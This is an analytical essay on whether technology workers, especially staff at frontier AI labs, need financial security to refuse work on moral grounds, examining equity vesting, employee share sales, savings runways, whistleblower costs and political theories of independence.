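# Whether financial security is a precondition for principled refusal by well-paid technology workers

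## What refusal means and how technology workers are paid

Principled refusal means declining on moral grounds, and at some personal sacrifice, to do one's work, continue it or keep silent about it. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had just left OpenAI, would not promise never to criticise the company, although he expected to lose a stake worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Was he able to refuse because he could live without that money, or would he have done the same with no savings?

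Other technology workers face versions of the question when an employer asks them to build a surveillance tool, targeting software for a weapon, or an AI model that they believe nobody can control. The question is most pressing at the frontier labs, the companies developing the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of their staff think the work could end in catastrophe, and many earn far more than engineers elsewhere. People who believe that workers need money before they can refuse usually mean financial security, which is having enough accessible money to meet one's needs for as long as it might take to replace a lost job. A rough measure is the runway, the number of months a person can live on accessible savings without pay. Both terms exclude wealth that a person cannot yet spend, which can be most of what a technology company employee owns.

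### Forms of refusal

What a worker loses by refusing depends a good deal on the form of the refusal. Turning down a job offer risks nothing the worker already has. The loss is normally a forgone gain, which is money the person would have received by joining (or, for someone already employed, by staying) and whose absence causes no hardship. Hardship here means a loss that leaves someone unable to meet ordinary needs or obligations. Even turning down an offer may well cause hardship for a graduate with rent due and no other offers.

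Inside a company, a worker can object to a plan while still carrying it out, or can decline a particular task. Objecting mostly risks a manager's good opinion, a place on the better projects, and perhaps the next promotion. Declining a task also risks the job, because in most of the United States an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason that the law does not specifically forbid, and refusing an instruction is an easy reason to give. The risk depends heavily on whether somebody else can take over the task. A large company can quietly move one engineer off a military contract, while a team of four has fewer people who could take over the work.

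A public letter spreads the risk because several hundred signatories are harder to dismiss than one, though future employers can still see each name. Reporting to a regulator and going public both take information outside the company, so the law starts to matter as much as savings. The law may protect a worker who reports to a regulator if a statute covers the subject, but the worker may wait a long time without pay for that protection to take effect. Someone who talks to journalists usually has less protection and may be sued for breach of confidentiality, and later employers may hesitate to hire them because they spoke out.

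A worker who resigns is certain to lose money. The salary stops on a known date, employer-provided health insurance generally ends with it, and so does any equity the worker has not yet earned. Other forms of refusal carry a chance of retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, legal threats or other punishment for objecting or reporting. A cautious person will therefore want enough savings to survive a dismissal even if they plan only to write a memo raising an objection. A worker who resigns may also have to decide whether to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise a former employer, which companies often seek in exchange for money or equity. Kokotajlo had already given up his salary when he faced that choice.

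### Salary, equity and the wait for cash

A technology worker's monthly salary covers living expenses. Much of the rest of their pay is equity, meaning shares or rights whose value depends on the company's. Equity comes mainly as options, which let the worker buy shares at a fixed price even if the share price rises, or as restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares once the worker meets certain conditions.

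Equity usually becomes the worker's own over time, on a schedule called vesting, and a worker who leaves normally loses whatever has not vested. Walker's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* describes the standard startup arrangement as four years of vesting with a one-year "cliff", an initial period in which nothing vests. If a new engineer is granted 4,800 shares on those terms, with monthly vesting after the cliff, 1,200 shares vest at twelve months and another 100 vest each month until the end of the fourth year. An engineer dismissed for a refusal after eleven months would lose the whole grant, but would keep a quarter of it if the dismissal came six weeks later.

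AI companies have been loosening the vesting cliff, the time a new hire must stay before receiving any equity. OpenAI shortened its cliff from the industry's twelve months to six in April 2025, and in December it told staff that it was dropping the cliff altogether, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), which adds that Elon Musk's xAI made a similar change that summer. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI wanted new employees to take risks without fearing that they would lose their job before their first equity arrived. The company presumably meant technical risks rather than moral ones. Still, it was acting on the belief that people are more timid when a large payment depends on keeping their job, and the change helps a new hire who declines a task as much as one who backs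 an odd research idea.

Vested equity in a private company is not cash, because the shares have no public market. Staff mostly wait for the company to organise a sale, in which they can sell their shares to outside investors or back to the company. The company decides when to hold a sale, who qualifies and how much each person may sell. Maginative's *Anthropic Launches First Employee Share Buyback at $61.5 Billion Valuation* reports that current and former employees with at least two years' service could sell up to 20% of their holding, to a maximum of $2 million. An eligible employee with $1 million in shares could therefore raise up to $200,000 before tax, but someone who had joined eighteen months earlier could not sell any. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* reports that Anthropic required only one year's service for a later sale, at a valuation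 of about $350 billion.

OpenAI's sales have been larger. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million, and about 75 people sold the full amount, which comes to roughly $2.25 billion, a third of the total. Sellers had to have held their shares for two years or, according to Fortune (2025), to have worked at the company for two years. Either rule would exclude recent hires, who make up much of the staff at a fast-growing company. In August 2026 OpenAI completed another sale of about $7 billion, this time buying the shares itself, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026).

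This is generous for a private company. Walker says OpenAI's equity is far easier to sell than equity in ordinary startups, or even in most large startups that have not gone public. An engineer at a small startup may hold vested shares for years without a chance to sell them, and the shares are worth nothing if the company fails.

A stock market listing gives the shares a public price, but staff can rarely sell everything at once. They normally agree not to sell during a lock-up period, commonly about the first six months after the listing. Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, staggered its lock-up. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports from the prospectus that directors and officers other than the founders, together with current and former employees and consultants, could sell up to 315 million shares in total on the first day of trading. For all holders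 under lock-up, further batches of 303 to 353 million shares follow on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, then 1.7 billion after the annual results and the rest over the following year. Staff may still be unable to sell when the lock-up on their shares ends. Cooley's *Shares Eligible for Future Sale*, the law firm's model wording for companies preparing to list, states that sales also remain subject to securities rules and the company's own insider trading policy. Such policies typically forbid staff to trade in the weeks before results.

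Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, so a worker who could not sell lost about a fifth of the shares' opening value in two days of trading.

### Rich on paper, short of cash

Press figures for staff wealth tend to omit these steps. When Anthropic listed, Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the combined windfall of its roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) shows how such a number is calculated. It multiplies the offer price of $83 by the sum of about 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which implies an average of $43.9 million per worker. But none of the stock units had yet met their service condition, so employees would lose some $85 billion, over a third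 of the total, by leaving. The calculation also ignores tax, and Anthropic has not published how the equity is distributed among employees.

Option holders also have to pay for their shares. At Anthropic's average exercise price of $2.91, an employee with 100,000 vested options needs $291,000 to turn them into shares worth $8.3 million at the offer price. After a listing, the holder can generally sell some shares to cover the bill, but before one it can be a serious obstacle. Workers may owe US tax on the paper gain when they exercise, even if they can't sell any shares, and many option plans give employees who leave only about three months to exercise their options or lose them. According to 金融界, the longer a company puts off listing, the more its staff's equity becomes a tax and cash-flow problem.

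So two colleagues with identical pay packages can differ in how long they could live without a salary. Two engineers might each hold $2 million in shares they cannot sell and spend $8,000 a month. If one has $40,000 in the bank and the other has $200,000, their savings would last five months and just over two years respectively. Both are millionaires on paper, but only the second is financially secure in a way that would help after a dismissal.

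### What workers earn

OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of about 4,000, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). That is about six times the inflation-adjusted figure for Google when it went public. A few enormous grants can pull this average well above what a typical employee receives. Salaries are easier to interpret, and for many OpenAI roles they start above $200,000. In August 2026, Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). At the top of the market, Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers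 Is Bad for the Future* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026).

These salaries matter more for refusal than the equity does, at least in the early years. Someone with a $350,000 salary can probably save a year's living expenses fairly quickly without selling any shares, unless the money goes to debts, dependants or San Francisco housing. For that person, resigning mostly means giving up future gains.

Ordinary software engineers are well paid by most standards but earn far less than the best-paid technology workers. The median American software developer earned about $133,000 in 2024, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The gap in equity may also be widening. Walker reports that the average equity package for a startup employee hired in 2025 was 50% smaller than in 2022, measured in shares, while pay for AI and machine-learning engineers rose by more than 30% in a year.

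Contractors usually work for an outside agency and receive no equity from the company whose product they work on, and that company can often end their assignment at short notice. Some of them do disturbing work. In 2023 Time magazine reported that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI, through the outsourcing firm Sama, took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. According to Fore, an OpenAI software engineering intern earns $60 an hour.

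Workers whose visa depends on their job may earn as much as their colleagues, but losing the job also puts their right to stay in the country at risk. A holder of an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Savings do not extend this deadline, so financial security as usually understood covers only part of the risk these workers face.

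### Three claims about money and refusal

The claim that workers need money before they can refuse has three possible meanings, and evidence that refutes one may not affect the others.

The strict claim is that workers cannot refuse without financial security. A single well-documented refusal by someone who lacked that security counts against it. The documentation must cover other sources of security, such as a partner's income, family money or a waiting job offer, because giving up a fortune does not show that a person was insecure. Kokotajlo, for example, risked most of his family's wealth, but that does not show whether he could have paid the bills without it. Defenders of the strict claim may reply that "cannot" only meant "cannot without hardship". That makes the claim true by definition, since lacking financial security means being exposed to hardship when the pay stops.

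The likelihood claim is weaker: financial security makes refusal more likely, but people refuse without it. Stories about individuals, however moving, cannot settle this one. It compares two rates, and it holds only if

P(refuse | secure) > P(refuse | not secure)

among workers who are otherwise alike. A list of known refusers gives something else, namely the share of refusers who were secure. Imagine a lab with 1,000 staff, of whom 900 are secure, and suppose that ten people refuse. If nine of the ten are secure, the refusers look like a wealthy group, yet exactly 1% of each group refused and security made no difference. If seven are secure and three are not, most refusers are still well off, but the insecure workers were almost four times as likely to refuse.

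A comparison that found equal rates of refusal among secure and insecure workers, or a higher rate among the insecure, would therefore be evidence against the likelihood claim. A fair comparison is hard to make because secure workers tend to be older and more senior, and often have more unvested equity at stake. A researcher could use the eligibility rules for share sales to compare employees who had just passed the two-year mark when a sale opened with those who had just missed it, since the two groups should differ in little except cash.

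The excuse claim is that workers who lack financial security cannot fairly be blamed for not refusing. This is a moral claim, so a survey alone cannot refute it. The strict claim would support it if true, because it seems unfair to blame people for failing to do what they could not do. But the excuse claim could still be true if the strict claim is false, since one indebted engineer's resignation does not prove that every indebted engineer ought to have resigned. The arguments against the excuse claim concern what hardship excuses and to what extent. Few people would accept a mortgage as an excuse for certifying a bridge that the engineer knew would fall, which suggests that the excuse weakens as the harm grows. Its strength also depends on the form of refusal. Someone with two months' savings may have a good excuse for not resigning but a poor one for saying nothing when a manager asks whether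 anybody sees a problem.

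## The case that refusal depends on financial security

*Minority Whistleblowers* (Sussek, 2023) explains that economists who study whistleblowing usually assume employees weigh the expected costs and benefits before they report anything. The whistleblower may benefit little, since stopping an accounting fraud changes little in their own working day. The costs can be ruinous, depending largely on how much the person has saved.

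### What a refusal can cost

The expected cost of a refusal is the chance of retaliation multiplied by the loss it would cause:

expected cost = p × (lost pay + lost equity + legal fees + damage to later earnings)

Workers who lose their jobs go without pay until they start the next one. To estimate the probability p, Sussek cites a 2017 survey by the Ethics and Compliance Institute in which 44% of respondents said they suffered retaliation after reporting misconduct. The most common forms were shunning, verbal abuse and poor performance reviews, so the chance of losing one's pay is presumably much lower. Workers who do lose their pay can't count on the law to restore it. Sussek calculates from US government data that employees win or settle fewer than a quarter of the retaliation complaints they pursue.

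Kenny, Fotaki and Bushnell, in *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, tried to measure how much whistleblowers lose financially. They interviewed 58 whistleblowers and surveyed 92, seeking people who had lost or left their role because they spoke up. Lost income and expenses averaged about £217,000 per person, and about £484,000 among those whose income fell, spread over roughly eight years. Those who spent time out of work were unemployed for an average of three and a half years. Of the 40 people who gave figures for legal costs, ten had spent more than £100,000. Many participants were found through advocacy groups, and government employees were heavily represented in the survey. The figures therefore indicate how large the loss can be when a disclosure ends badly, but an engineer can't use them to estimate how likely that is.

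Some evidence suggests that workers respond to the consequences they expect from speaking up. Sussek compared complaints to the US workplace safety regulator in counties that did and did not explicitly protect LGBTQ+ employees from discrimination. During Pride Month, when public attention makes it more awkward to punish such employees, complaints rose in the unprotected counties relative to the protected ones. Respondents to an accompanying survey experiment were less worried about retaliation in that month. Workers' savings had presumably not changed, so money is only one of the factors they weigh.

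It matters because the same loss hurts more the less a person has. A worker who reasons this way refuses when

M > p × [u(S) − u(S − L)]

where M is the weight of the moral reasons, S is the worker's savings, L is the loss, and u(S) is how well off those savings leave the worker. Economists commonly assume that each halving of a person's money hurts about equally. On that assumption, a loss of $50,000 hurts someone with $60,000 about 70 times as much as it hurts someone with $2 million, because it takes five-sixths of the first person's savings and a fortieth of the second's. Two colleagues with the same conscience and the same manager could then reach opposite decisions.

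### Two workers

The figures in this example are invented. Worker A and worker B both refuse an instruction, lose their jobs and take nine months to find new ones.

| | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible savings | $60,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Monthly spending | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| Runway | 6 months | 80 months |
| Spending over nine months | $90,000 | $225,000 |
| Position at the end | $30,000 short | $1,775,000 left |
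| Unvested equity lost | none | $6,000,000 |

B forgoes a gain of $6 million, a sum A may never own, but can still pay every bill. A forfeits no equity but runs out of money six months into a nine-month job search. To make $60,000 last the full nine months, A would have to cut spending by a third from the first day, without knowing how long the search would take. Otherwise A faces the hardship of borrowing, relying on family or missing the rent.

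Legal fees widen the gap between A and B. One whistleblower interviewed by Kenny and colleagues recalled a lawyer who wanted $20,000 up front and $500 an hour after that. The first payment alone would shorten A's runway from six months to four, and B's by less than a month. If the job search lasted three and a half years, the average among the unemployed whistleblowers, A would need $420,000. B would spend $1.05 million and still have $950,000.

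Averaging the possible outcomes hides A's problem. If each worker has a one-in-four chance of dismissal, A's expected spending while out of work is $22,500, which A could cover from savings. But A will either keep the job or need the full $90,000. B's expected loss, including the lost equity, is about $1.6 million, so comparing only the averages would suggest that B has far more reason to keep quiet. The economic case for security therefore works only if hardship matters more to people than the size of a loss, and if B can regard the $6 million as money not yet earned.

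Savings also affect what happens after the refusal. Interviewees told Kenny and colleagues that financial pressure pushes whistleblowers and their lawyers to settle with the employer instead of fighting to stop the wrongdoing. Some American regulators pay rewards for information, but the money comes too late for someone in A's position, who might have to settle within months of objecting. Sussek notes that in 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, took two years on average to open an investigation and bring a lawsuit, and whistleblowers can apply for a reward only after the case succeeds.

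### Dependence as a loss of freedom

A political version of the argument applies even to an employer who never retaliates. Writers in the republican tradition, which predates the American party, held that people who live at another person's mercy are unfree, however kindly that person treats them. James Harrington, a seventeenth-century English political writer, thought that anyone who could not live on their own resources had to be a servant. Thomas Jefferson believed that dependence made people subservient and easy to corrupt, and he wanted a republic of farmers who owned their land.

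When Jefferson fell out with his own government and resigned from George Washington's cabinet in 1793, he had an estate to return to. Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, recounts that Jefferson spent two quiet years there, at Monticello, before leading the opposition in the election of 1796. Enslaved people worked the estate, so his power to refuse depended on the labour of people who could not refuse.

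In *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013), the philosopher Karl Widerquist defines a free person as one who can effectively accept or refuse cooperation with other willing people. He shortens this to "the power to say no", and he wants everyone to have it. He opens his account with Garrison Frazier, who spoke for a group of former slaves at a meeting with the Union general William Sherman in 1865. When Sherman asked how they could best secure their freedom, Frazier asked for land. Without land, they would have to work for whoever owned it, and many did end up working for their former masters.

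Widerquist argues that people need resources to live, and that property law lets owners keep everyone else away from those resources. Someone who owns too little must therefore work for an owner, even if they can choose which one. So a free person needs what Widerquist calls an exit option, meaning unconditional access to enough for a decent life, and he thinks a basic income from the government is the best way to provide it. He retells Amartya Sen's story of Kader Mia, a labourer whose children had no food at home. In 1944 Mia went looking for work in a riot-torn part of Dhaka, although his wife had told him it was too dangerous, and a rioter stabbed him to death.

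The theory also covers highly paid engineers, although they are far better off than Kader Mia. Widerquist lists seventeen reasons why a person might object to taking a job, and the first is an objection to its goals. He also explains that because comfortable workers have good jobs they would do anyway, they seldom notice that they lack the power to refuse. An engineer might be happy at a company for five years and discover this only when it signs a contract to build targeting software.

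Widerquist considers people free if they have enough for a decent life, even if they must work to get more, so the unvested $6 million has no bearing on B's freedom. A is harder to classify. Widerquist requires a lasting exit option, so having had one at 25 does not make a person independent at 35, and A's savings would last only six months.

Widerquist's standard is stricter than most refusals need, though. He asks whether people can refuse every employer, while a worker with a moral objection usually needs to refuse only one. If A can move to a bank or a hospital and write harmless software there, A can leave the objectionable job even if A can't afford to live without a job. The most common objection to Widerquist's theory is that people who share in what society produces have a duty to work. That objection doesn't apply to workers who leave one employer for another, because they are still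 working.

### Somewhere else to go

Having an alternative is central to the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Unhappy members of an organisation can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. Voice carries more weight when the organisation knows that the speaker could leave. An engineer with another offer can say "I'll go if this ships" and expect a manager to believe it, while the same words from someone without an alternative would be unconvincing. Exit requires an alternative rather than a fortune, although savings give a person time to find one.

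Hirschman later decided that he had been too timid about voice. The Intercept's *Should Officials Resign When the Government Goes Crazy* (2017) quotes a later essay in which he wrote that voice comes with special energy from "those who have nowhere to exit to". He was thinking of Barry Goldwater and George McGovern, outsiders who stayed in their parties, fought, and won presidential nominations. Their example counts against the idea that people need an exit before they will speak, but it applies poorly to most offices. A party can't easily dismiss its members for arguing, whereas most American employers can dismiss a worker who does. Workers with no exit and no protection against dismissal therefore have little room to act, even when they have strong reason to care.

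*Resignation in Protest* (1975), by the political scientist Edward Weisband and the lawyer Thomas Franck, is the fullest study of officials who left over a disagreement. It covers senior American resignations from 1900 to 1970. According to Shapiro, only 8.7% of those who resigned did so in public protest. Of these protesters, 3% regained a post as senior as the one they left, compared with 20% of those who resigned quietly. In Britain, more than half of those who resigned went public, and 45.2% of them returned to an equal or higher office, a slightly larger share than among those who resigned quietly.

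The American figures cover few people. According to The Intercept, there were 34 protest resignations, so the 3% who regained their rank was one person. Shapiro also objects that the statistics cannot distinguish resigners whom Washington shut out from those whose party lost office or who no longer wanted to return. Still, a gap between 3% and 20% would discourage an ambitious official, whatever its cause.

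Weisband and Franck's explanation, as Shapiro summarises it, has little to do with household money. They blamed an American ethic of "team play" that ends the careers of people who break ranks. Davis (2017), in *Muslim Ban or Otherwise*, quotes their conclusion that "ostracism, rather than respectability" is the likely reward, and advises unhappy officials to resign quietly, if at all, with some bland excuse. Wealth had evidently not made American cabinet members willing to break ranks, since Weisband and Franck described cabinets as full of upper-class "yeasayers" from the corporate world, who could presumably have lived for years without a salary.

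A British minister who resigned usually remained a member of Parliament, and so kept a salary as well as a platform and colleagues, which money alone would not have supplied. Weisband and Franck wanted to copy this by filling the US cabinet with members of Congress who would keep their seats, so that anyone who resigned from the cabinet would still have a job.

More recent events fit their view of Britain. In July 2022, 62 resignations ended Boris Johnson's time as prime minister (Robert Walker, *Boris Johnson*). Those who resigned generally kept their seats, and Rishi Sunak, the second minister to go, was prime minister within four months. The United States has changed more. Clark (2022) counts more than a hundred federal officials who resigned on principle during the first Trump administration, many of them acting together. Her count may include people who left without a public protest,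 so it is not directly comparable with the earlier 34. Even so, it suggests that resigning together can partly make up for the lack of a guaranteed job, because a group is harder to ostracise.

### Security beyond savings

Savings are thus only one source of security. A fuller version of the runway also counts money that keeps coming in:

runway = savings ÷ (monthly spending − household income that continues)

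If A has the same savings but also a partner who brings home $7,000 a month, the savings fall by only $3,000 a month and last twenty months, more than enough for a nine-month search. But Widerquist insists that people must be independent of their spouses as well as their employers. A partner's salary protects A from the company only while the partner agrees to the refusal and the relationship lasts.

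Health insurance makes refusal harder in the United States. Someone who leaves a company with at least twenty employees can usually keep their group cover for up to eighteen months, unless the company dismissed them for gross misconduct. But they normally have to pay the whole premium, often around $2,000 a month for a family. With that expense, A's savings would last five months instead of six. For a parent whose child needs expensive treatment, losing cover altogether may be worse than losing the salary.

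Workers on H-1B visas whose job ends have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and they may also have to restart part of an application for permanent residence that the old employer was sponsoring. B's $2 million would support a comfortable life in another country, but it would not by itself let B's children finish the school year in California.

For technology workers, easy re-employment may matter more than any of these. If A could find a job in three months, A would have $30,000 left and count as secure. Researchers with rare skills can often expect to find one that quickly. But a refusal may lengthen the search. Of the 77 people who answered Kenny and colleagues' question about blacklisting, about seven in ten said it had happened to them. A worker who goes to the newspapers should probably plan for a longer search than one who leaves quietly. Sussek points out that minority employees tend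 to have weaker safety nets and fewer job opportunities, so the same savings give them less freedom to quit.

### Refusing without security

Marshall Harris, who joined the State Department in 1985, told The Intercept that a lecturer warned new American diplomats during training about a diplomat who resigned on principle, could not find other work and ended up pumping petrol in Virginia. Harris resigned in 1993 over American policy in Bosnia, one of four diplomats in their thirties who did so in those years. He went to work for a congressman, and two of the others became a professor and a schoolteacher. Their cases show people giving up secure careers after hearing that they would regret it, but The Intercept does not report what any of them had saved, so the cases can't settle whether people refuse without financial security.

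Kenny and colleagues' interviews are better evidence against the strict claim, that workers cannot refuse without financial security. All but three of the 58 whistleblowers had trouble with the costs of speaking up, and two of those three were comfortably off and at retirement age. One of the other 55 was living with her parents at 53. Nearly all of them, then, spoke up without enough money for what followed. Perhaps they first reported their concern expecting thanks and not foreseeing the cost, but 90% of the people surveyed had raised theirs more than twice, by which time most must have had some idea of how their employer was taking it. Some technology workers have also refused with little saved. At least one of these people is very likely a clear counterexample to the strict claim.

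Such cases are consistent with the likelihood claim, that security makes refusal more likely. If hardship deters people at all, some people in A's position will still refuse, but fewer than if they had two years' savings. Sussek cites two studies in which more generous unemployment benefits increased whistleblowing, as the claim implies. The silence of American cabinets is a reason not to expect too much from money alone. It would refute the claim only if poorer officials in the same posts had resigned as often, and there were few poor officials to compare.

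Widerquist offers the best support for the excuse claim, that workers without security cannot fairly be blamed for not refusing. He holds that people are forced to act when they have no acceptable alternative, even if they have some alternative. He observes that some enslaved people chose death over servitude, and that their choice did not make the others' labour voluntary. By the same reasoning, an engineer who resigns without savings is admirable, but the resignation does not prove that colleagues without savings were free to follow.

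How much financial insecurity excuses a worker who doesn't refuse depends on how bad the consequences of refusing would be. A debt of $30,000 is a serious burden, but an employed engineer can eventually pay it off, so it excuses less than a child's lost medical care and far less than Kader Mia's hunger. How the worker became insecure also matters. An engineer who supports two parents on one salary has a better excuse than a colleague on the same pay who spent that money on a boat, even if both would run out of money in the same month.

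B has $2 million in the bank, so if B stays silent, fear of hardship is neither the reason nor an excuse. Based on the calculation, the likely reason is the $6 million.

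## The case that high pay makes refusal harder

Worker B has $2 million in savings and would give up $6 million by leaving, and both sums come from the same high-paying employer. Higher pay lets people save more, but it usually increases what they would lose by refusing. It may also change what they spend, how much they want and what they believe about their work.

Whether the money itself makes refusal harder depends on a ratio. If each halving of a person's money hurts about equally, as the earlier calculation assumed, then the financial reason to stay is

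reason to stay = log((S + G) ÷ S)

where S is the worker's savings and G is the forgone gain. Someone with $500,000 who could gain $1 million by staying has the same reason to stay as someone with $5 million who could gain $10 million, because each would triple their money. A raise that doubles both S and G changes nothing. So high pay makes refusal harder only if the stake grows faster than the savings, or if the pay affects the worker in some way that this formula omits.

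### A new grant every year

Suppose an engineer receives $1 million in shares on joining a company and another $1 million each year, and each grant vests in four equal yearly parts. If the share price stays the same, the engineer's unvested equity just after each year's vesting and new grant is $1.75 million after one year, $2.25 million after two, and $2.5 million from the third year on.

| Years at the company | Unvested, with one grant only | Unvested, with a new grant every year |
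|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | $750,000 | $1,750,000 |
| 2 | $500,000 | $2,250,000 |
| 3 | $250,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 4 | none | $2,500,000 |
| 10 | none | $2,500,000 |

With a single grant, an engineer has less to lose by leaving each year. With yearly grants, an engineer who has been there for three years or more and leaves just after a grant always gives up $2.5 million: $1 million from the newest grant and $750,000, $500,000 and $250,000 from the three before it. Even at the lowest point, after one year's shares vest but before the next grant arrives, leaving would cost $1.5 million. Staying and declining a task puts the same money at risk. If the chance of dismissal is one in twenty, the expected loss on $2.5 million is $125,000.

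Some companies avoid gaps between grants on purpose. Wealthfront's *The right way to grant equity to your employees*, by Andy Rachleff, who co-founded Wealthfront and the venture capital firm Benchmark, recommends "evergreen" grants for all staff. These start two and a half years after an employee joins and come every year, each worth a quarter of what a new hire in the same job would get. Rachleff wants them to begin before the first grant has fully vested, because "cliffs" (drops in pay when a grant runs out) "cause people to raise their heads to consider alternatives". He is worried about losing staff to rival recruiters, but employees who don't consider alternatives also have fewer occasions to ask whether their work is right.

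There is good evidence that unvested equity keeps people in their jobs, even when they have no reason to fear hardship. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018), in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, studied a change in American accounting rules that led 723 companies to let their executives' options vest early. This allowed a departing chief executive to keep, on average, about $800,000 more in options. The change took effect at different times for different companies, depending on when their financial year ended, which let the researchers separate its effect from other causes of turnover. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of options that vested early raised chief executives' voluntary departure rate from 5% to 21.2%.

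Ordinary employees also respond to vesting, though a single grant mostly delays their departure. Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018), in *The Option to Quit*, found that a large option grant to a broad group of staff cut departures by about 2% of the workforce a year for three years. In the fourth year, when the options had probably vested, 87% of that reduction reversed. Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, estimated the delay at three to five months and found that option holders' quitting rate rose by 88% to 239% shortly after vesting.

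Presumably few of these people were leaving on moral grounds, so the studies show how equity affects quitting in general. But even a short delay can defeat the purpose of a refusal. An engineer who objects to a product launching in March, but stays until her shares vest in June, will have helped launch it.

Equity may also make it harder for colleagues to resign together. Hoffmann and Vladimirov (2025), in *Worker Runs*, model a company whose skilled workers are hard to replace, so each departure worsens its prospects and may prompt others. The company can limit this risk with vesting equity or a bonus pool, which pays the remaining workers more when others leave. If ten researchers plan to resign together under such a scheme, each has more to gain by staying while the others leave.

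### Pay for work not yet done

One reply is that the engineer doesn't own the $2.5 million, because it is pay for work they won't do if they resign. Few people would say that an engineer on a $400,000 salary loses $4 million by resigning ten years before retirement. Leaving today instead of a year from now costs the engineer that year's salary and the $1 million of shares that would have vested, but it spares them a year of the objectionable job.

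I think this reply is right about hardship but too quick about the money. In the first three years the company granted $3 million in shares, of which only $1.5 million vested. If each grant was payment for the year that followed it, the company is still holding back $1.5 million for work already done, and only the newest $1 million is for the year ahead. The contract normally makes vesting depend on continued service, which supports treating all the unvested shares as future pay. But an engineer who accepted a lower salary in exchange for equity may reasonably feel that some of it is already earned, and people tend to mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size.

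A better reply is that equity frees people once it has vested and they have sold it. After four years, the engineer has received $2.5 million in vested shares, and the same amount remains unvested. After ten years, the engineer has received $8.5 million, and the unvested amount is still $2.5 million. If we ignore tax and spending, the formula makes the reason to stay nearly two-thirds weaker at ten years than at four. Repeated grants keep the dollar amount lost by leaving constant, but a person who saves can more easily afford that loss as the years pass.

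A rising share price can give even an engineer with savings a stronger financial reason to stay. Suppose the engineer sells $2 million of vested shares to be safe, and then the price triples. The unvested shares triple in value while the savings stay the same. Anthropic's unvested stock units were worth about $16 million per employee on average at the offer price, and few people can have saved close to that from a salary.

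Competition between companies can reduce how much an engineer loses by leaving. Google has sped up vesting to stop rivals from hiring away its best researchers, according to Fortune (2026). If the yearly $1 million grants vested over two years instead of four, the most an engineer could lose by leaving would fall from $2.5 million to $1.5 million. Some people leave regardless of the vesting schedule. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before his stock options would have vested.

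### Mortgages and school fees

High pay can also make people less secure if they commit it to things they can't easily give up. Chetty and Szeidl (2007), in *Consumption Commitments and Risk Preferences*, modelled households that spend much of their budget on goods that are costly to change, such as a home. In their model, these commitments make people more cautious about moderate losses.

To see why, imagine a family that takes home $25,000 a month and spends all of it, with $15,000 going on the mortgage and school fees. One parent could leave a frontier lab for a university, which would cut the family's income by $5,000, or 20%. If the family keeps the house and the school, the whole cut falls on the other $10,000, so spending on food, travel and everything else halves. A family without commitments could trim everything by a fifth. Under the assumptions economists usually make about how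 people value spending, commitments multiply a household's aversion to a small risk by

W ÷ (W − x)

where W is total spending and x is the committed part. For this family the multiplier is 2.5.

The effect weakens for very large losses, because the family will sell the house and spread the loss over its whole budget. Commitments should therefore most strongly deter moderate pay cuts, such as those that come with moving to a university, a charity or a less controversial company. Chetty and Szeidl also found that commitments give people a motive to take gambles with large payoffs, because a huge bonus could buy a different house, while a modest one only adds to the part of the budget that the family can already adjust. Waiting for a stock market listing is a gamble of this kind for an employee of a private company, who has to stay to keep the whole stake.

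Savings can cancel the effect. If B faced the same $5,000 monthly shortfall, $2 million would cover it for 33 years. The people in difficulty are those whose spending has risen with their pay. An engineer who takes home $15,000 a month and spends $10,000 saves $120,000 in two years, enough to cover twelve months of spending. A colleague who takes home $25,000 and spends $22,000 saves $72,000 in the same time, which would last just over three months. The better-paid colleague is much less able to cope with being dismissed, but most of that difference comes from spending choices that an employer's pay policy doesn't force on anybody.

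### How much would be enough?

In June 2026 Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked staff at the labs how much wealth they would need before they left. Ngo remarked that the answer is usually either a level they have already reached or always more. People who have already reached their level are staying for a reason other than money, while people who always want more will never have enough, because a target of twice their current wealth rises whenever their wealth does. Another million dollars would not help either group to refuse.

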